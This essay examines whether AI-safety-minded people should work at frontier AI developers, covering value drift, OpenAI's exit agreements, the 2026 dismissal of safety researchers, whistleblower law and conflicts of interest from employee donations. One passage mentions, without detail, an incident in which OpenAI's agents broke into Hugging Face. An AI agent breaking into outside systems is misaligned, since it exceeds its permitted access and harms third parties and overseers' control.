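| Influencing the company from inside | One of the main advantages | A bonus, but probably not a big reason to join |
| Money and social pressure | A reason for unusually sensitive people not to join | One of the main disadvantages for everyone |
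| OpenAI | Seems reasonably inclined towards safety | Recent events cast doubt on its priorities |

OpenAI was responsible for most of those events. After the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, several senior safety staff left in spring 2024, complaining of a lack of support. The company had reportedly not given their team the computing power it had publicly promised, and it dissolved the team after they left.

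The overall verdict was "it's complicated" both times, and 80,000 Hours has made only small changes since 2024. It lists four downsides: changes of mind that employees wouldn't endorse, conflicts of interest, pay that makes it hard to leave, and stress. The job is stressful because a conscientious employee has to keep asking whether her work is harmful.

80,000 Hours also rejects the common excuse that taking a harmful job makes no difference because someone else would do it. A company that offers someone a job probably expects her to do it better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that good staff are scarce. The same reasoning supports joining a safety team, since a strong researcher would add something the next candidate wouldn't.

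80,000 Hours is wary of the argument that it is acceptable to take a somewhat harmful job in order to do more good later, because people can use it to justify unethical behaviour. It recommends trying hard to build the same skills elsewhere, but it doesn't rule the argument out entirely.

Todd gave much the same answer in 2026. He considers the companies among the best places for technical safety research, partly because their researchers can get ideas into real products, though he noted that outside groups such as Redwood Research have also done excellent work. He warned that it is very convenient to conclude that the most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing, highly paid company. He wants anyone who concludes this to have a concrete plan that works better there than elsewhere.

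### Eleven advisers who disagreed

For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that advance capabilities. Eleven replied. 80,000 Hours had sought out people with a range of views, so the number on each side doesn't show how common each view is in the field.

One adviser who favoured taking such jobs noted that roughly 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021. One more researcher would increase that number by 1/6,000, which seemed tiny to the adviser compared with the good a recruit might do as a future leader in AI safety. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, a year of the recruit's work would bring powerful AI closer by about an hour and a half.

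An adviser on the other side thought that AI talent is extremely concentrated and that top researchers single-handedly account for large amounts of progress. Someone who contributes a hundred times the average would bring powerful AI closer by about six days for each year of work. Frontier developers also employ only some of the field's researchers, so each of their staff probably matters more than a typical conference author. The argument that one researcher barely speeds up AI is therefore stronger for an average beginner than for the exceptional people these companies most want to hire.

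It also works less well for an organisation that advises thousands of people, because if 600 of them follow the same advice, the increase is 10%. Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* led to a public exchange about this. Ellen complained that 80,000 Hours listed commercial and engineering jobs at frontier developers on its job board, where readers could apply without seeing its warnings. He thought a community that openly refused such work could achieve more than individuals who each weighed their own case. Benjamin Hilton replied for 80,000 Hours that even a role outside safety can be the best career step for some readers.

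Two of the eleven advisers warned specifically that employees' views might change. One had noticed that people at these companies tend to think, or come to think, that alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that motivated reasoning and conformity explained much of this. The other would not be surprised if someone joined to learn machine learning, made friends with AI researchers and ended up dismissing the danger without hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. The 2023 guide repeated this warning in very similar words.

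Yet both of these advisers supported some capabilities jobs for people who are still learning. The first expected the skills a junior employee gains to do more good than her work does harm. The second supported such a job only if she stayed in touch with people who worry about AI and followed their research. The advisers most opposed to capabilities work hardly mentioned drift. They objected to the work's effects on the world, and would have objected just as much if every employee's values stayed the same.

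### Joe Rogero's case for never joining

When software engineers ask Joe Rogero whether to work for a frontier developer, he always says no. He thinks the main product of these companies is research that makes AI more powerful, and that none of them is on course to keep superhuman AI under control. His advice covers safety roles too, because he thinks most safety work at these companies either helps them build bigger models or gives them an excuse to. He has an answer to each of the usual reasons for joining:

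- To the hope of learning machine learning, he replies that the companies are so selective that anyone they would hire as a researcher can probably already do good research elsewhere. He also thinks that high turnover and limited mentoring make them poor places to learn.
- He credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark safety research, but doubts that one more researcher would substantially improve the odds. Her contract might also stop her from taking an important discovery outside.
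- An employee who hopes to warn the public may be too junior to see the crucial information. She can probably do it only once before the company moves her away from sensitive work, and the danger may never become obvious at a single moment.
- Someone who hopes to take the place of a less careful person is assuming that she won't be much better at advancing capabilities, that she will improve safety, and that she has nothing better to do. Rogero thinks policy work is better.

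The first reply matters most for career capital, because the job adds only what she couldn't learn elsewhere. But even a good researcher can learn a lot from larger experiments. Rogero and 80,000 Hours also disagree about whether the companies teach people well, and neither offers data.

Rogero's view of safety roles depends on how hopeless he thinks the companies' efforts are. Todd thinks differences on this point explain much of the wider disagreement. People who expect a catastrophe and see little hope in alignment research tend to think that only an indefinite pause would help, while people who think humanity will probably survive are keener to improve the odds from inside the companies. If Rogero is wrong about alignment research, a blanket rule against taking these roles would keep some useful researchers out.

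Whether or not his pessimism is justified, a blanket rule has one advantage over deciding case by case, because the person judging whether a job is an exception is usually the person who wants it.

### Learning now and doing good later

Suppose Hana can start work at a safety nonprofit now, or spend three years in a capabilities role first. Call the good she would do in a year at the nonprofit one unit, so ten years there produce 10 units. If she goes to the company, she does no good for three years, but her new skills let her do 2 units a year for the remaining seven, or 14 in total. She might not leave, though. If p is the probability that she follows through, and she does no good otherwise, the plan is better only if

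14p > 10,

which means p must be above 71%. Suppose she would certainly follow through except that the job adds a 10% risk each year that she loses interest. Her chance of following through is then 0.9³, or about 73%, and the plan is only just ahead, with 10.2 units on average. Small changes to the example make a large difference:

| Change to the example | Probability of following through that the plan needs |
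| --- | --- |
| None | 71% |
| The company years do half a unit of good each | 61% |
| The company years do half a unit of harm each | 82% |
| They do that harm, and it continues for seven more years if she stays | 86% |
| She becomes 1.5 times as effective, not twice | 95% |
| Only the next five years matter | It loses even at 100% |

With a 73% chance of following through, Hana should take a role that does some good in the meantime, such as a decent safety role, but not a harmful one. In the last row, she would have only two useful years after leaving the company, producing 4 units instead of 5.

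People drift at nonprofits too, and drift anywhere does more damage to a plan that leaves the good until later. Suppose everyone has a 5% chance of drifting each year, and the company adds its 10% on top for three years. Going straight to the nonprofit would then produce about 8.0 units on average, and the plan to work at the company first would produce about 7.5.

Hana also has to guess how long she has. Todd advises people to plan over at least five to ten years and to think about when they could have the most impact, which may be just before or after AI matches human abilities. He considers three scenarios: AI automates AI research within a few years, takes until the 2030s to do so, or stalls for longer. If Hana thinks it equally likely that only five years matter and that all ten do, she needs an 83% chance of following through on her plan.

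Todd still favours some investment in skills. He argued that a year spent becoming 20% more productive would make up for the lost work in about four or five years, and so would be worthwhile even for someone with only five years to plan for. But if those five years include the training, the remaining four would produce 4.8 years' worth of work at the original rate, slightly less than the 5 produced by starting work at once. The training year would break even after six years in all, or after five if the trainee also did a little useful work during it.

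Hana should also compare her plan with faster ways to learn. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Todd described how people can move into work on AI risk within months by taking a short course, talking to possible employers and doing a project to show them. If six months of training made Hana 30% more effective, she would produce about 12.4 units over the ten years, and the company plan would need an 88% chance of follow-through to beat that.

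A new graduate gives up little by postponing direct work, because she couldn't do much yet, but a senior official would give up influence she already has. The plan looks best for a beginner who would learn far more at the company than anywhere else. However, Rogero's point about selective hiring suggests that few beginners get in.

### What people do afterwards

The best data on later careers come from programmes that train people for AI safety, not from frontier developers. One of the largest, MATS, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about twelve weeks. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four rounds, and 72 (46%) answered. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, either in a job or independently, and only one person reported working on capabilities.

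Including late answers, three former participants classed their work as capabilities. Two worked on pretraining at Anthropic, although one also worked on alignment, and the third was helping start-ups that aimed to improve safety. So some people do move from safety training to capabilities work, but people's labels for their own jobs are unreliable. People who had left the field may also have been less likely to answer. If 10% of those who didn't reply worked on capabilities, the true share would have been about 6%.

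Other figures roughly fit this range. An informal count of nearly 650 people from nine programmes found about 30, or 4.5%, at frontier developers but not on safety teams. MATS reported before its summer 2026 programme that about 80% of its former participants work directly in AI safety or security. A MATS staff member has put the ratio of safety to capabilities jobs among them at eight to one, which would mean about 10% work on capabilities. The 4.5% and 10% figures don't measure quite the same thing, since some capabilities jobs are at other companies and some jobs outside safety teams are not in capabilities.

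None of this shows how many people drifted. Someone working on pretraining could be in the second year of a plan like Hana's, could have forgotten her plan, or might never have worried much about AI. Most programme graduates also haven't worked at a frontier developer, so their careers are weak evidence of how the job affects people.

Data from MATS suggest that jobs at frontier developers are hard to get. MATS followed a group who stayed on after its main programme for extra research in spring 2024, and found 61% working full time on AI safety within five months. Most had aimed to work at a frontier developer, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and did.

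Such programmes also build career capital. In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, MATS asked what had helped them. Respondents mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times and professional contacts 24 times. MATS warns that engaged and successful people were more likely to respond, so these answers probably overstate the programme's benefits. But they suggest that people can gain some of the same benefits in a few months without working for a frontier developer.

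The evidence on former employees is mostly individual examples. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* encourages frontier staff to use influence that "may disappear soon" and mentions dozens of current and former employees who have done so. Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, an influential forecast.

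These people show that the plan can work, but not how often it does. Even sixty successes would be only about 1% of Anthropic's current staff, and nobody knows how many people joined a frontier developer intending to do the same and never left. Success can also be hard to define. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI partly over safety and then built another frontier developer.

Todd's impression is that people who disagree with a company's mission usually last only a couple of years, and that almost everyone especially worried about safety has left OpenAI. If so, many recruits like Hana would leave on time, though perhaps before learning everything they came for. His impression doesn't cover people who stop disagreeing, and they are the ones whose plans fail. To estimate what share of recruits follow through on their plans, to within about five percentage points, researchers would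 need to record the plans of roughly 320 recruits when they join and find out several years later what each one did.

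## Freedom to speak and independence from the company

Former employees who want to warn the public or advise a government need to be free to say what they know and to be believed, as well as to have the skills they gained at the company.

"Independence" can mean three things. A person is free to speak if no contract or threat stops her from criticising the company. She has no stake if she gains nothing when it succeeds. The third meaning is that other people believe she has no stake, whether or not they are right. A former employee might be free to say anything she likes while owning $5 million in shares, or might have sold every share and still owe the company confidentiality. A legislator might distrust someone with no shares and no contract just because she worked there for six years.

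No experiments directly address employees' freedom to speak or their independence from the company. The evidence consists of leaked documents, laws, published policies and what people on each side of a dispute have told reporters.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them for life from criticising the company or even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Vox exposed these terms in May 2024, in a passage that Willison reproduces.

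Golden handcuffs normally work through shares an employee hasn't earned yet, but OpenAI was threatening to take back shares people had already earned. A California employment lawyer told Vox that this was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI policy researcher, refused to sign anyway. He said he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

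The secrecy did further damage because outsiders could not tell whether quiet former employees were content or had been silenced. Suppose 100 people leave, 40 of them are seriously worried, and half of the worried ones would normally speak out. Outsiders who know that rate would hear 20 warnings and could infer that 40 people were worried. If the agreement silences all but two of those 20, outsiders who don't know it exists will conclude that only four people were worried.

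Sam Altman apologised and wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. Days later Vox published further leaked documents, which Gizmodo took to suggest that he had known, because he and other executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. One of these papers, which Altman signed in April 2023, helped set up the company that handled staff equity. His signature makes him responsible, but it doesn't prove that he knew, because executives sign long documents without reading every clause.

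On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and never would, whether or not they had signed. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now", the company said in a statement carried by NBC Los Angeles. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release covered most former employees. The exceptions were people whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them.

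The threat of losing their shares could keep employees quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, because they had no way of knowing that it wouldn't. OpenAI says it never took anyone's shares, and that may well be true. Its documents also let it punish former staff more mildly by excluding them from tender offers, which were then almost their only chance to sell. In June 2024, it promised current and former employees equal access to those sales.

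Former staff could now criticise OpenAI, but they still had to keep its secrets. That same month, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. They asked companies to set up anonymous ways to report danger, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that they gave few details about their concerns. The agreements may have kept them from saying more, or there may have been little to reveal.

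### The dismissals of October 2026

Two years later, a dispute arose at OpenAI over whom current employees could talk to. Around 1 October 2026, the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wang had coined the term "pacing", used in the July staff letter, for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up.

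Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) collected the explanations that the three say they received:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator investigating the incident | He was the technical contact for METR, so talking to it was his job. OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. |
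| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared any, and he thinks the stated reason was a pretext. |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department didn't remove it when she asked. |

On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied having leaked to *The Information*, a news site that had reported concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its new Astra model. They also feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

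OpenAI rejects this account. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that each of the three had broken its rules more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote to staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company didn't publicly specify what the researchers had done (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). METR declined to comment.

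Later in the month, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the company suspected them of leaking model designs. It had some reason to be nervous, because police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met.

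Disappearing messages are weak evidence either way. Someone leaking secrets would use them, but so would many people who work on security and like their chats private. Redwood's researchers had also examined OpenAI's internal records of the Hugging Face incident with its permission. The public can't tell whether these chats went beyond what OpenAI had allowed without knowing what was in them.

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, asked Altman on 29 October what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. The dismissals would be easier to judge with a written list of the rules each person broke and evidence of how the company had treated other staff who broke them. If engineers outside the safety teams had kept similar chats and kept their jobs, the researchers'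 account would look much stronger.

The dismissals have the same effect on people still at OpenAI whoever is right. An employee who doesn't know which conduct got three colleagues fired has to avoid anything that might resemble it, including conversations that the company permits. Dismissal would also cost her any unvested shares, on top of her salary. If she has $4 million in unvested shares and thinks that regular calls with METR raise her chance of dismissal by two percentage points, each year of calls costs her $80,000 on average. OpenAI's promise about vested shares doesn't cover that loss.

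### What the law protects

The main law written for AI whistleblowers is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting danger, or to silence them by contract. It has four important limits:

- It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety evaluator qualifies, but an engineer on a training team might not.
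- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- She can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her own managers, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Journalists and outside researchers are not on the list.
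- It doesn't cover most disagreements about policy. An employee who thinks that her company shouldn't be building powerful AI at all has to find some more specific danger to report.

Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and update the person who used it every month.

Under those limits, SB 53 might protect warnings that Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their managers, but it wouldn't protect messages to Greenblatt. If one of them sued and showed that a protected warning had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway. It would then have to produce the details it has kept private.

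More general laws fill some of the gaps. California protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. Federal law protects staff of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, when they report suspected securities fraud. Federal rules also prohibit any company, listed or not, from impeding people who want to contact the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the commission to investigate whether the company's agreements had done this. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

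Most of these laws protect people who report something illegal, but much of what worries AI safety researchers is legal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 that would also protect people who report serious danger from AI when no law has been broken. Congress does not appear to have passed it. In their letter to Altman, Casar and his colleagues asked him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information.

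### Limits that no contract states

A company can cancel a contract with a memo, as OpenAI did in 2024. Informal limits on speech are harder to remove because they are unwritten, and a manager may enforce them without noticing.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very powerful AI, left in October 2024 after more than six years. According to Fortune (2024), he said the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish about the risks of powerful AI, and told Fortune (2024) that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. Tom Cunningham, an economist, wrote in his farewell message that his team was turning into an "advocacy arm" for the company. Windows Central, citing WIRED, adds that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, dismissed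 the complaint in a memo to staff.

These three worked on different subjects and left at different times, which makes it less likely that one bad manager was to blame. But all three quit and complained, and a researcher whose papers went through review without trouble had no reason to tell a reporter. Any company also has to check papers for trade secrets, and an author may mistake a fair objection for censorship.

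Companies can also pressure employees through personnel decisions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, says he received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, and later lost his job. Zvi recounts in *OpenAI #8* that the company questioned Aschenbrenner about his views on safety and his team's loyalty before dismissing him. OpenAI has denied that it dismissed him over his security concerns.

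Leaving removes many of these limits. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February 2026, some with public farewells. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril". Posting such a letter would have been much riskier for someone leaving OpenAI three years earlier. Others try to settle what they can say publicly before they start the job. Joe Carlsmith, for example, reached an agreement with Anthropic about his public writing.

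### Former staff as officials and evaluators

Brundage also left because he hoped that a nonprofit would give him more credibility. He said that people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype when they come from someone in the industry. He was already free to say that AI was dangerous, but he wanted people to see that he had no commercial motive for saying it.

Someone who leaves Anthropic to test its models for a government may still not be independent of the company. She may own shares, have close friends there, and hope to go back one day. She may also have come to find its arguments convincing while working there. An agency can't inspect her motives, so it has to use facts it can check, such as what she owns and when she left.

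Former employees can still face doubts about their independence after they leave, as Paul Christiano did. He left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a research nonprofit, whose evaluation team later became METR. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) were threatening to resign over his expected appointment to the new US AI Safety Institute. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity, a concern that selling shares would not have resolved. He got the job the following month.

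Ethics rules for US officials, including those who test AI models at NIST, treat a financial stake and the appearance of one separately:

- It is a crime for an official to take part in a matter that would directly affect her own financial interests. A standard exemption lets her work on a matter involving a particular company if she owns no more than $15,000 of its listed shares. At $113 a share, that is 132 shares of Anthropic. The exemption doesn't cover shares in a private company such as OpenAI.
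- Even an official with no shares should normally stay out of matters involving an employer she left within the past year, if a reasonable person would question her impartiality. Her agency can make an exception.

An Anthropic employee who moved to NIST in December 2026 might not be able to comply quickly by selling her shares, because most of them would still be locked up. She would need a waiver or have to work on other companies' models.

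Britain leaves more to managers than the United States does. Civil servants, including those at the UK's AI Security Institute, must declare any shares whose value they could raise through their official position, and must follow their department's instructions to keep, sell or otherwise manage them. This can be as strict as the American rule, but outsiders can't tell unless they know what the department decided.

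Outside evaluators set their own funding policies. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it had been stricter in practice, turning down donations to protect its impartiality and its reputation for impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. These policies don't settle whether someone with $5 million in Anthropic shares may evaluate Anthropic's models, which seems the more pressing question now that thousands of people own such shares.

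Outsiders should also consider whether a former employee's statements serve her financial interests. A shareholder who calls her old company's models safe stands to gain if people believe her. If she calls them dangerous, she risks her own money, which makes the warning more credible. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his shares probably helped his reputation more than never having owned any would have. A rule that excludes all shareholders is simple to enforce, but it excludes warnings that go against their financial interests as well as reassurances that serve them.

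### Donations to the groups that judge the companies

Evaluators can turn away employees who own shares, but it is much harder for a whole field to refuse their donations. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Based on an estimate that each owned about 1.8% of the company, Transformer valued the seven pledges at $37.8 billion when Anthropic was valued at $380 billion. That was nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had donated in total. At the December 2026 share price, the pledges would be worth about $150 billion if the co-founders' percentages were unchanged, or somewhat less given the new shares Anthropic has issued since the $380 billion valuation.

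Other employees' pledges add to that, as does Anthropic's match of up to three dollars for each dollar donated. The total depends on how many other employees used the offer and how much they pledged.

Much of this money could go to groups that judge AI companies. Anthropic's revised safety policy recommends outside reviewers and requires that they have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that owns no shares could therefore still depend on the share price. Suppose a reviewer gets $6 million of its $10 million budget from people who donate a fixed number of Anthropic shares each year. A report that lowered the share price by 10% would cost the reviewer $600,000, enough to employ two or three researchers.

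Employees' donations could weaken criticism even if nobody softened a report. Suppose ten groups have $2 million each. Five want Anthropic to stop building powerful models, and five help it build them more safely. Anthropic's employees then donate $40 million. They sincerely think the second kind of work is better, or they wouldn't have taken their jobs, so they give it 95% of the money. The helpers now have $48 million and the critics $12 million. The critics' share of the funding has fallen from a half to a fifth, although no group has changed its opinions. New researchers will mostly train with the helpers, because those groups will have most of the jobs.

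This looks like the most serious form of the problem because a conflict-of-interest policy can't fix it. If METR turns the money down, a less scrupulous evaluator can take it and grow faster. But the critics in the example have $2 million more than before, and it takes less money to promote a good argument than a bad one. Critics can also look for other donors.

There are signs of the same pattern elsewhere. Transformer quotes an online commenter who predicted that donors from the industry would be reluctant "to bite the hand that feeds them", and that groups taking their money might lose credibility with the public. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. A funder might also turn her down because it thinks her approach won't work, and outsiders can't easily tell which explanation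 is right.

Employees could give through a professionally run fund to put some distance between themselves and the groups that judge their employer. But the main AI safety funds share many of the employees' views, so they might support much the same groups. Coefficient Giving has admitted that it provides a worryingly large share of the field's money and has asked for other funders to correct its blind spots. Anthropic's employees can't correct those blind spots if they let Coefficient Giving decide where their donations go.

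### Rowe's essay and the replies

Abraham Rowe, who had never worked at Anthropic, described in May 2026 how the expected money was affecting him. He had felt something similar in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was putting large sums into effective altruism. About six months before FTX collapsed in a fraud, he drafted a post about his unease, and he regretted never publishing it.

He thought Anthropic employees' donations would probably do good, and he didn't accuse the company of anything like fraud. But he was bothered by the effect on people's motives, including his own attraction to well-paid jobs near power. He had valued effective altruism for being demanding, and now the community seemed to be encouraging him to do what was comfortable. Someone had told him that moving to San Francisco would multiply his influence over the future by 10 to 1,000. Many people he knew were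 spending more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good.

This is one person's account of his own mind, and people judge their own motives poorly. He also acknowledged that he might just fit in less than he used to. But his essay is useful because he had noticed a pull and not yet given in to it, while people who have given in may no longer see it as one.

Some commenters defended the donations. One, Denkenberger, pointed out that donors could usefully give enormous sums in ways that don't require hiring anyone in the movement, such as cash for very poor people, and cited an estimate of about $1 trillion. If it costs about $5,000 to save a life by preventing malaria, and the cost didn't rise as donations grew, each $1 billion would save 200,000 people. A malaria charity doesn't need to be independent of Anthropic, so this answers most worries about the donations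 in general, but not the worry about evaluators.

Another commenter, Mjreard, suggested that people who disagreed with Rowe might just have different views about what does the most good, and that debating specific projects was better than debating the general mood. NickLaing had complained that the forum went too far in telling critics to argue the point itself and leave conflicts of interest out of it. He found Karnofsky's case for the revised safety policy less convincing than Karnofsky's usual arguments. He wanted readers to give somewhat less weight to the opinions of people with money or power at stake, but still discuss their arguments.

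Judging an argument on its merits works well when readers can check every step. If an Anthropic employee publishes a proof, it doesn't matter who pays her. This approach works less well when she asks readers to trust her impression of colleagues, or when she has chosen which of twenty internal results to mention. NickLaing's advice applies to those cases, which include most claims about how careful a company is.

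High pay also makes sincere motives harder to recognise. Another reply to Rowe quoted Benjamin Todd's observation that frugality used to be a hard-to-fake signal of altruism. Taking a job in AI safety was decent evidence that someone cared about the work when those jobs paid badly. Now that they can pay very well, outsiders find it harder to tell sincere recruits from people who want the salary, and have less reason to trust either.

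### One company with too many of the field's researchers

Anthropic's appeal to safety researchers creates a related problem. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) reports that Anthropic keeps hiring alignment researchers away from OpenAI, most recently Andrea Vallone, who had led safety research there. Others, such as Carlsmith, have come from nonprofits and funders.

Moving to Anthropic may make sense for an individual researcher, who would have good colleagues to learn from and strong models to study. The researcher may also achieve more there if Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to act on the findings. But the rivals lose the people who would have argued for caution, and each additional researcher at one company probably adds less than the one before.

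As a toy example of this trade-off, suppose that 200 safety researchers work at two companies, and that the benefit at each company grows with the square root of the number of researchers there. An even split produces 10 + 10 = 20 units of safety, while putting 180 at the first company and 20 at the second produces about 17.9. If the first company gets twice the benefit from the same number of researchers, the even split produces 30 units and the uneven one about 31.3. The best split is then 160 and 40. So it can be worthwhile for more researchers to work at a more careful company, but not for all of them to work there.

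This leaves out the work researchers do in checking each other. Suppose that three separate institutions each have a 60% chance of missing a flaw in a safety method. If they make their mistakes independently, all three miss it about 22% of the time. If their researchers all move to one company and come to share its blind spots, the chance that they all miss it rises towards 60%. Real institutions are never fully independent, so the loss would be smaller, but hiring more people at the same company wouldn't make up for it.

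Concentration also makes outside review harder to staff. Governments and evaluators need people who understand frontier models, and if most of those people work at Anthropic, the reviewers will have to hire from the company they are reviewing. Under the US rules, a researcher who left Anthropic for a government agency would normally have to wait a year before working on a matter that involved the company, unless the agency made an exception.

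## What employees can do to protect their judgement

A government can keep a former Anthropic employee away from Anthropic's models for a year, but nobody does anything similar for current employees, so they have to choose their own safeguards. 80,000 Hours recommends staying in touch with people outside the company who worry about AI, noticing when the job changes, and being ready to quit. Darius Meissner's 2018 advice to effective altruists on avoiding drift is much longer and includes writing letters to one's future self, doing regular reviews and making binding pledges.

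Meissner called his suggestions tentative and largely intuitive, and 80,000 Hours also relies on judgement rather than data. The relevant experiments involved jars of coins, savings accounts and cigarettes, so applying their results to AI companies takes some guesswork.

80,000 Hours also thinks these jobs suit people who are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. It is hard for applicants to judge this about themselves. Meissner warned that people underestimate how much social dynamics motivate them, and tend to think they are more moved by rational arguments than others are. It is therefore safer for applicants to assume that they are about average.

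### Friends and advisers outside the company

Friends outside the company mainly protect against conformity. 80,000 Hours warns employees against talking only to people whose income depends on the company's success. It suggests that researchers spend some of their working time with an outside safety group.

For one person who replied to Meissner, listening to a book about effective altruism did not make up for a lack of contact with others interested in it. They had left a nonprofit to train as a nurse practitioner and stayed interested in effective altruism, but never met the local group. Most of their classmates wanted a comfortable life, and the student avoided telling them how little difference one extra clinician makes. By the end, they wanted to spend more on their appearance, had large student debts, and expected to choose their first job partly for the salary. They said their values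 had drifted, though the debts are an example of lifestyle drift.

Friends can also notice things that an employee won't admit. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes joining the company in a junior role in late 2022. He doubted that its approach to alignment would work for much more capable models, but his colleagues were brilliant and he distrusted his own liking for grand theories, so he suppressed his doubts. In December a friend told him that he was obviously unhappy at Anthropic. He agreed, but he kept losing the arguments at work and concluded that he needed better ones.

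Consulting the wrong outsider can be worse than consulting no one. One night Vendrov couldn't sleep and messaged a stranger whose tweet about language models had bothered him. The stranger referred him to a friend. On a call, the friend said he didn't trust the co-founder who had persuaded Vendrov to join, and that he himself was professionally trained in getting people to talk to him. Vendrov considered reporting the call to Anthropic's security staff. He wrote this account from memory more than three years later, but it is still a good reason to choose advisers before a crisis.

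Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle. If an employee can't describe the test results that reassured her, her friends have to take her word that they are reassuring. But they can still ask whether she has changed her mind since last year, and whether she can say why. Friends who don't share her fears can ask this too. An atheist who also replied to Meissner said he would be concerned if his most religious friend stopped going to church and felt indifferent about it, because the friend might be struggling.

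### Views written down before joining

Before she starts, an employee could write a dated note recording how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, what she thinks of the race argument, and what work she expects to do. This protects against the kind of change Tom went through, where a worry fades and he can't say when or why. Meissner suggests adding a list of the ways she would accept her values changing. For example, she might accept trusting the safety tests more if they caught deliberately planted faults, but not if she had merely got used to them. The list leaves her free to learn but makes some excuses harder to use.

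The note should also describe the job, because jobs change gradually. Vendrov was told he could help set Anthropic's strategy for beneficial uses of its models, but found that others had already made most of the decisions. When he complained that he wasn't working on projects he believed in, his manager told him to work longer hours to fit them in as well. 80,000 Hours advises employees to act when a role stops having the effect they wanted, but to choose carefully which complaints to raise, since some could hurt their chances of promotion.

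Meissner recommends making commitments public, so that the fear of losing status helps people keep them. But the same fear discourages people from admitting they were wrong. Someone who has told thousands of readers that a company is reckless may cling to that view after the evidence has changed. A private note avoids this problem but is easier to ignore.

Rereading the note probably works best with a specific question in mind. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies with conflicting results. Asking participants whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had supported the other side reduced their bias, while telling them to be unbiased did not. Similarly, in the negotiation experiment, listing the weaknesses in one's own case brought the two sides' predictions much closer together.

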